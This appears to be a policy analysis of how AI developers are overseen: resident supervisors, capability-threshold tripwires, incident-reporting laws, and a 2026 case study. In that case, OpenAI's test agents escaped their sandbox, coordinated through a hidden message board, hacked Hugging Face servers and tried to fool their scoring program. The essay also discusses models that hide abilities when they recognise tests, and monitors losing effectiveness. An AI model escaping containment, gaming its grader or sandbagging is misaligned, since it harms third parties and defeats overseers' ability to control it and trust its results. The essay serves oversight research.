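Bennett argues that AI companies need "dedicated continuous supervision", with a permanent team for each company. Supervisors could demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. They could read logs of models' outputs and written reasoning, and test versions without the usual safeguards. They would start by checking how the company manages risk and investigate further when something looked wrong, for example by trying to repeat a surprising safety test.

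The proposal builds on a 2025 paper by Peter Wills, who would let supervisors "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" a model's deployment. Without that power, an inspector might be able to do little more than object, like the members of Congress who heard about secret operations.

Bennett argues for continuous supervision mainly because the greatest dangers may come before a release. A company could use its newest model internally to help build the next one, and the model might sabotage that work or escape the company's control. An inspector who tests only finished products would arrive too late to prevent either.

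Bennett doesn't think supervisors need to be based at the company. Nuclear inspectors have to examine physical equipment such as pipes, but most evidence about AI is digital, so supervisors could do much of the work remotely, as British bank regulators do. This seems right for reading logs, but people often say things in person that they would not put in a log. For example, OpenAI's directors learned about the unapproved test in India from an employee in a corridor. A small office at each company and a larger remote team would probably work better than either alone.

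AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff and have read-only access to internal logs and company communications. Since no team could read all of this, AI tools would search it for possible violations. The inspectors would still have to check the results by hand, and the message-searching tool described earlier produced about 1,000 false alarms a month.

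Other proposals rely on private inspectors. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that government should authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Developers that chose to join would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* also favours private auditors, partly because governments may lack the expertise and agility. Private bodies could probably hire specialists faster than a government agency. But certifiers that developers choose would be as tempted to be lenient as auditors that managers choose, and the government would need enough expertise to notice when they were.

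AI companies support some of this in principle. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and monitor how its abilities change. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the plan depends on measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessor institutions that mostly do not exist yet.

### What access outsiders have in 2026

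Government access to AI models still centres on their release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after they became public. The published terms did not mention stationing officials at the companies.

The UK AI Security Institute has had some continuing access to OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had been testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse since May, and that the testers could use unreleased prototypes of them. Repeated testing can reveal when a safeguard gets worse after an update. This access is still much narrower than that of a nuclear inspector, who can walk into a meeting and learn about something he did not know to ask about.

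The US government gained more influence over AI model releases in 2026. President Trump signed an executive order to set up voluntary testing of frontier models, but Ball called this testing a compulsory approval system in practice. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, then its latest model, over security fears. OpenAI also appeared to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. By August, ARI (2026) was reporting that the administration regularly blocked releases without specifying its criteria.

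The Fed knew a lot about Silicon Valley Bank but was slow to act. The US government has shown that it can act quickly on AI, but officials do not learn how a company is using a model internally by stopping its release. The company could keep the model for its own engineers, and officials would then learn nothing from pre-release tests about what happened next.

METR has come closer to the work of an inspector, with its test inside Anthropic in March 2026 and its investigation of OpenAI's agents after the July break-in. METR had unusual access in both cases, but each was a separate project with its own terms. An inspector with a permanent right of access would not need to negotiate new terms after each incident.

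### Capture, expertise, security and cost

Inspectors who spend years with one company may start to share its views or hope to work there, a problem called regulatory capture. Bennett accepts that continuous supervision tends to make it worse, because supervisors have a lot of discretion and work largely in confidence. AI companies can also pay far more than a government agency. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and having one team examine the same issue at several companies.

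The NRC discourages resident inspectors from attending social events with plant employees, but it has relaxed its limit on how long they can stay. In 1997 the limit was five years, and NRC staff wrote that it seemed to have helped inspectors stay objective (NRC 1997). They were already planning a trial of a seven-year limit, and the limit is now ten. With longer stays, inspectors learn more about a plant and their families move less often. Under the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors at certain nuclear fuel facilities can also stay for ten years, but must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site.

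Ten years would be too long for an inspector to stay at an AI company. One who joined OpenAI in 2016 would have started before it built its first GPT model, and much of what he learned in his first years would be of little use now. A long stay is less useful there than at a reactor, but the risk of capture still grows. Two or three years, with a few months' overlap between inspectors, seems more sensible. Rotation would not have solved everything at Davis-Besse, where a new inspector could have believed the same explanations about leaking valves.

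Expertise is harder to secure than independence. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and AI companies want to hire them too. But not every inspector needs that expertise. The NRC recruits from the navy, the nuclear industry and universities, then trains its inspectors. It expects resident inspectors at fuel facilities to be generalists and sends specialists for detailed work. An AI inspector could check whether staff had run the promised tests and read the monitoring alerts, and call a government institute when a result needed expert judgement.

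Bank and nuclear supervisors have established measures of risk, but experts do not agree on how to measure an AI model's safety. Bennett thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. The lack of agreed measures also makes bad supervision harder to recognise, because a company can't easily tell whether an inspector has found a real danger or is just being cautious. Supervisors should at least have to give written reasons for stopping a model, which would answer part of ARI's complaint about unspecified criteria.

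Inspectors would also create a security risk, since a spy could recruit one or steal an inspector's password. To reduce this risk, Bennett proposes that inspectors examine a model's internal workings at the company's offices instead of taking a copy away. Access to all of a company's messages is more dangerous, because one stolen account could expose them all. The company would want a record of what inspectors read, but managers would learn from it what the inspectors were investigating. The CIA once searched computers that Senate investigators were using, so inspectors would have reason to want someone independent to keep the record.

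Continuous supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents could do great damage and there are few companies to watch. Bennett counts between three and six US companies at the frontier. Six teams of 20, as large as the Fed's biggest in 2014, would need 120 people. If each person cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and support, the government would spend $60 million, which it could recover through fees, as financial regulators often do. Inspectors would also take up engineers' time, as frequent audits do, so they should read the logs before asking for a meeting.

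## Tripwires: weapons cost limits and AI capability thresholds

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about its weaknesses and still spent more than a year deciding what to do. With a tripwire, overseers make that decision in advance, before anyone has a reason to argue that this case is special. A working tripwire has five parts:

- a quantity that somebody measures
- a limit
- a schedule for measuring
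- a person who must report a crossing
- a consequence that follows unless a named person stops it

Without the last part, a crossing produces only another report.

### How the Nunn-McCurdy law works

Congress has had a tripwire for weapons costs since the early 1980s. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (Schwartz and O'Connor, 2016) traces its history and explains how it works. The tripwire applies to the Pentagon's largest weapons programs and compares each one's current cost with a baseline estimate that officials approved earlier.

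| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Cost per unit, calculated with and without development costs |
| Limits | "Significant" breach: 15% over the current baseline or 30% over the original. "Critical" breach: 25% over the current baseline or 50% over the original |
| Schedule | Every quarter |
| Who reports | The program manager tells the service's head of acquisition, immediately if costs have crossed a limit. The service then tells Congress |
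| Consequence | After a critical breach, the Pentagon must end the program unless a senior official certifies that it should continue |

The limits based on the original baseline close a loophole. Suppose a missile is expected to cost $100 million and its price rises by 14% three times. If officials revised the baseline after each rise, the program would never cross the 15% limit, even though the missile would end up costing $148 million. The third rise would still take the program past the 30% limit, which is measured against the original baseline.

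Regular reports are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, a 2025 fact sheet by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. If costs jump on the first day of a quarter, the regular report may not show the increase for about four months. The manager's duty to report a suspected breach immediately should shorten this delay, but only if the manager suspects one.

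### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's planned replacement for its Minuteman III nuclear missiles. The Pentagon approved it for full development in September 2020. On 18 January 2024, the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach of the program's cost limits, according to the Department of Defense. The Air Force first estimated the cost increase at 37%. By law, the breach required a full review.

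The review took almost six months. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review* gives the Pentagon cost office's new estimate of $140.9 billion for a modified program, 81% more than the 2020 estimate. Most of the cost growth was in the launch facilities and control centres. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Sentinel would also be at least three years late, a year more than the Air Force had predicted.

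The missile system's cost estimate probably rose so much between January and July because people outside the program examined the costs more carefully, not because the system itself became that much more expensive. Frequent measurement doesn't help much when the underlying estimate is too low. The law had required quarterly cost reports since 2020, but the increase was already well past 25% by the time Congress heard of a breach.

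William LaPlante, the under secretary for acquisition, then had to end the program or certify it. On 8 July he certified that Sentinel was essential to national security, that it had no alternative, and that its new cost was reasonable. He also certified that it mattered more than the programs that would lose money to pay for it, and that managers could control further cost increases. In June 2026, officials broke ground on the project's utility corridor in Nebraska, Air Force Materiel Command reported.

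Representative John Garamendi complained that the review did not consider whether the country needed to keep its land-based missiles at current levels, according to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *The Price of the Sentinel Nuclear Weapons Program Keeps Going Up* that the Pentagon had not published its analysis of why costs rose. The watchdog argues more generally in its fact sheet that the law reacts late and lets the defense secretary keep any program, however large the overrun.

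These are fair criticisms, but the breach had consequences. LaPlante withdrew the 2020 development approval and told the Air Force to restructure the program. He also had to sign a public decision, whereas nobody at the Fed had to sign anything to leave Silicon Valley Bank's enforcement action unfinished.

The threat of termination was weak because the Pentagon considered the missile indispensable, and the official who could save it worked there. A review body for an AI program might do better with a milder consequence, such as returning to the previous model, and a rule that someone who does not run the program must sign any exception. Managers can live with an old model for a few weeks, so the person who signs has less reason to grant an exception.

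### Anthropic's thresholds since 2023

AI developers use capability thresholds for a similar purpose. A threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. The company promises to take extra precautions once a model has that ability. Anthropic set out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Several laws now require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

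The first version had a clear consequence. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Eight revisions later, much of the policy works differently. The main changes were:

| Version | Timing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests every three months | Pause unless safeguards for the next level are ready |
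| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests after six months of improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute | Deploy only with the required safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months | Publish an assessment of the risk; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same interval, but a report can describe the position up to 30 days earlier | Same, and Anthropic's trust can now request an outside review |

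(Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods.)

Anthropic has given reasons for most of these changes. In 2024 it admitted finishing its latest tests three days late and said the three-month interval led to rushed work (Anthropic 2026, policy log). The delay was minor, but the complaint about quality is plausible, since frequent audits cause similar problems elsewhere. Anthropic also stopped asking its board to approve the tests in advance because the best ones changed too often. That made it easier to keep the tests up to date, but directors no longer had a say in how staff measured the danger.

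Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause for a different reason. The company argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is serious, because a pause by one company could leave the public no safer. But Anthropic now promises to delay only when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. A director would find it hard to insist on a delay that depends on what rivals are doing in secret. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances, but it is not obliged to.

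### Who decides that a model has crossed

Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic's own experts assess the risk and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can continue. They "promptly" send the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the directors normally learn of it only after it is made.

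The board and the trust must approve a report beforehand only if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks rivals' models already pose. The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust, and receives quarterly updates on possible violations that employees have reported.

The public might wait seven months for an account of a new model. If engineers start using the model internally the day after the date that a Risk Report covers, that report comes out 30 days later without including it, and the next one can come up to six months after that. Anthropic must publish sooner if an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed, but the 30 days allowed for this start when the company decides that they do. The Pentagon's briefings to Congress on model assessments have the same weakness.

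Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any report that covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers see an almost complete version and have 30 days to comment publicly. But the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so its managers largely control whether this requirement applies. The trust is the most useful check on that decision because it can ask for a review whatever the company concludes.

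### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. An employee group, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders and can halt a release.

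OpenAI therefore still links crossing a threshold to a specific consequence. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions. This change was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had previously measured the risk that remained after precautions. More importantly, OpenAI might now relax its requirements if a rival had already released a similarly dangerous model, though it said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

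Both companies' policies thus depend partly on what competitors do. The Nunn-McCurdy limits would be much weaker if the Air Force could raise them whenever the Navy overspent.

OpenAI said its 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework focused more sharply on the most important risks and set stronger requirements for reducing them (*OpenAI's Our updated Preparedness Framework (2025)*). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's analysis, agreed that the structure had improved but found little in the framework about how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework covers only specific dangers that somebody has named and can measure.

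A danger can drop out of a framework, as manipulation did in 2025, when OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework and said it would deal with it through its terms of service. In May 2026 manipulation returned as one of four risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

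### The biology judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had crossed only the lower threshold.

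On 9 November Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, and again judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results of a trial in which participants used the model on demanding scientific tasks:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time needed to reproduce the work without the model, as estimated by graders | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
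| Participants who said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it | 27 of 32 |
| Highest score for feasibility | 3 out of 10 |

The first two results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time. The third suggests that the experts' plans would probably not have worked. Anthropic also found that the model often misjudged which technical details mattered and how new an idea was. Since CB-2 concerns replacing expert judgment, these weaknesses are good reasons to think that Mythos 5.2 does not reach that threshold.

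Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. The estimate of time saved had risen by 79% since Opus 5.5, and no outsider could say whether another 79% rise would change the decision. He described these assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes", though he thought most of the decisions were good.

He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. Each model looks like a small improvement on the last until somebody finds a way around the remaining weaknesses, which a user with better software might do months after release. Some of the trial's participants had trouble with the tools around the model, so better tools alone might improve the results.

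Testing each model before release reduces this danger, because even a large jump should show up in the new model's results. It does not address jumps that users bring about after release, or risks from internal use before the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models.

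Anthropic argues against fixing the tests in advance because such tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger requires. But a fixed threshold could trigger a second opinion without deciding whether the model is too dangerous. Suppose the board had decided that outside biologists must examine any model that saves experts more than 12 working days. Mythos 5.2 would have exceeded that limit, and the biologists could still have agreed that 3 out of 10 was reassuring.

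### A limit of two and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, but the number has not made the threshold much easier to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. If models normally improved ninefold a year in effective compute, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year.

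The company found this threshold harder to apply as its models approached it in 2026:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic says it is getting harder to rule out an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so requires overly subjective judgments |
| 24 February | It rewrites the whole policy |
| 2 April | It explains that "double" refers to overall progress in AI, not researchers' productivity |
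| 8 July | It explains that AI's help does not count if other factors slow progress enough to cancel it out |
| August | Its public Risk Report says AI has not yet sped up research by a factor of two |
| 5 November | METR publishes its reviews |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and it described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the likely error in the estimate, so "not yet" misled readers about the safety margin.

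METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review appeared 113 days after that date, when Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 and was four days from releasing Mythos 5.2. It was a valuable check on the company's reasoning, but it came too late to affect how Anthropic used the July models.

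METR can work faster with narrower access. It recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before release, and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research (METR (2026)). That test relied mainly on ordinary access to the model and some information from the company, while the slower study used much more internal data.

Others were more certain that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz also disputed Anthropic's decision. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Readers cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent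 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

The dispute is partly about what crossing the threshold would change. Under the current policy, crossing it would not by itself stop Anthropic from training or releasing models. It could require an outside review, and METR had already done one. When a company expects so few consequences, it has less reason to dispute the definition, but its board also gains less from knowing whether the threshold has been crossed.

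### Why the limits keep moving

A company that rewrites a limit just before reaching it may be avoiding the consequence. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand, and eight days later it put the standard into effect for the first time. The 2026 explanations of "double" also ruled out readings under which models would have crossed the threshold sooner.

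Cotra's calculation shows how much the April explanation matters. Better methods are only one source of AI progress, alongside more computing power for training, so doubling overall progress would require methods to improve about two to three times as fast. Improving methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra thinks the required speed-up in labour may now be nearer ten times, since easy discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. If the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, those reports would have put the company far past it.

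An honest company would also revise its thresholds most often as it approached them, because people often discover that a definition is ambiguous only when they have to apply it. Anthropic says that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some of its 2026 changes also strengthened oversight, such as giving the trust the power to approve outside reviewers and requiring the company to disclose when it redacts something.

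Congress dealt with moving baselines by keeping the original baseline as a second limit. AI companies could do the same by stating in each report whether a model would have crossed the threshold under the previous definition as well as the new one. A board could then approve a better definition while still tracking results under the old one.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, either by acting more carefully or by hiding an ability, whereas a missile cannot affect its own cost estimate. The cities in Zou's study had to know the monitoring dates in advance to adjust their behaviour, but a model that can recognise tests can do so even if the tester chooses the date at random.

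Suppose a test reveals a dangerous ability 90% of the time when the model does its best. If the model recognises the test and holds back in 40% of cases, the chance of detection falls to 54%. Repeating the test may add little, because the model may recognise it for the same reasons.

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Both reports make a good test result weaker evidence than it used to be, though neither shows that the models hid dangerous abilities.

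Developers can look for such behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning and monitoring its actions, but these checks are getting weaker too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are declining. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A review body should therefore ask how testers checked whether the model had recognised the test, and treat "we saw no sign of it" cautiously.

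Tripwires based on real work avoid part of this problem. Each week, an analyst in the benefits program could randomly select 100 claims that the model had rejected and have caseworkers check them. If the caseworkers found more than eight wrongful rejections, the analyst would tell the committee's chair that day, and managers would return to the previous model unless the chair signed an exception.

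If 4% of rejections are normally wrong, chance alone would set off this tripwire in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If February's model raised the rate to 12%, there would be an 86% chance that the first weekly sample set it off and a 98% chance that at least one of the first two did, so the committee could keep meeting every quarter.

A developer cannot wait for real attempts to build biological weapons, so it still has to rely mainly on tests to assess that risk. It can allow for errors in the tests by setting the limit well below the dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's first policy included such a margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The company dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

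## Incident reporting laws and the OpenAI agent break-in of July 2026

A tripwire can catch only the problems that somebody thought to measure. To learn about other problems, overseers depend on a person who notices them and a rule that makes that person report them. California has had such a rule for the largest AI developers since January 2026. The European Union also has one, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

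In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. Some OpenAI staff had seen early signs about six weeks before, but it isn't clear that any law required OpenAI to report them.

### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

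- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

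Only the fourth kind of incident covers a near miss, and it excludes deception that happens during a test designed to bring it out.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the same office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it, including OpenAI.

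| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Large developers, with revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What counts | The four kinds above | Critical safety incidents | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches |
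| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | State officials | The EU's AI Office |
| When the clock starts | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that one occurred | Company learns that its model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
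| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but a company can take weeks to decide whether an event counts. If it decides after three weeks, it can still meet New York's deadline by reporting on day 24. The American fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and a smaller share for the leading developers.

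An Illinois law signed in July requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audits don't depend on the company's own judgement, they could find incidents that a company missed or chose not to report. But if agents escaped in June, an audit in December would come six months after the incident.

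Under all three reporting duties, the company must report to government officials but doesn't have to send those reports to its board. A board that wants to hear about incidents has to write its own rule requiring the company to tell it.

### What the agents did

In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not plan to release. It then tested how well some of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, an exercise that gives each AI agent a piece of software to break into. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

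The agents found a way to leave one another messages in software they shared. They also used it to reach the internet, and from there they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded private code. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

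METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, although many recognised that it was outside their task.

The test contributed to the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents concluded that their task was impossible and tried to trick the program that scored them. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, although OpenAI (2026) had first said that they were looking for test solutions. They gained nothing from the attack because OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

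Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the others were "clearly unethical" and left the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). None of the refusals that METR or OpenAI describes reached a human in time to stop the attack.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report dates most of the events:

| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
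| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission and use exposed logins belonging to Hugging Face users | Around this time, one OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to the hacking test and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the shared software, and start to rebuild it |
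| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public |
| 19 July | A third alert | OpenAI's security staff, who begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
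| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack, but the company didn't yet know whose system it was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection 55 days after 26 May and nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face stopped the attack within about two days. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company under attack can see the damage, while a company running a hacking test expects to see hacking. That may be why the on-call staff did not stop the test in June. For the same reason, responders in a test of dangerous abilities need to know exactly which actions are out of bounds.

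The dates are much less complete for senior people and officials:

| Group | When it learned |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's engineers | One team saw early signs in late May; responders identified the company's role on 20 July |
| OpenAI's executives | Date unknown; presumably by the announcement on 21 July |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Date unknown; OpenAI said on 21 July that it was regularly briefing the committee |
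| Hugging Face | Of the break-in by 13 July; of OpenAI's role on 20 July |
| The FBI | Of the break-in before OpenAI noticed its agents' role, according to Reuters; exact date unknown |
| California's attorney general | Date unknown |
| The public | Of the break-in on 16 July; of OpenAI's role on 21 July |

The FBI entry comes from Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which relays the Reuters report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to the trade newsletter Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO story. "The start" could mean 16 July, 21 July or some other date.

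OpenAI told Fortune (2026) on 24 July that the board committee was overseeing its review. But the technical report does not give the date when the committee, which had the power to halt the tests, first heard about agents escaping. If it first heard on 20 or 21 July, it missed three earlier chances to ask questions: the team's observation in May and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

OpenAI accepted some of the blame in its August summary, writing that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" (the longer technical report, published the same day, has "could have"). It said the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. As at Davis-Besse, the people who saw the early signs were not the ones who could act on them.

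The company also had a tool for reading agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the tool's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, and it's easier to catch an attack after studying it.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The on-call staff made the opposite assumption on 27 June. The company is also listing behaviours that staff must escalate and deciding who can stop a test or approve restarting it. A board committee could ask for a role in these procedures.

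### Whether any law required a report

Of the two state laws, only SB 53 was in force in July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the break-in clearly doesn't fit three of the law's four kinds of incident.

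The fourth is harder to rule out, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it applies. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. On the other hand, METR found that when agents reasoned about disguising their actions, they were trying to fool an automated scoring program, not people. OpenAI could also argue that the incident did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

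OpenAI may have filed a report anyway. California keeps such reports out of public records, so outsiders can't check. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

The EU's rules seem to fit the incident better, because the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was involved. It is less clear how the rules apply to the unreleased model that did most of the damage. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the EU could not fine model providers until 2 August, two weeks after OpenAI discovered its role.

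Suppose that the deadlines of all three laws had applied. The date of the report would then depend mostly on which event started the clock:

| Event that starts the clock | 72 hours (New York) | 5 days (EU) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: early signs | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: first alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: second alert | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
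| 20 July: OpenAI identifies its role | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

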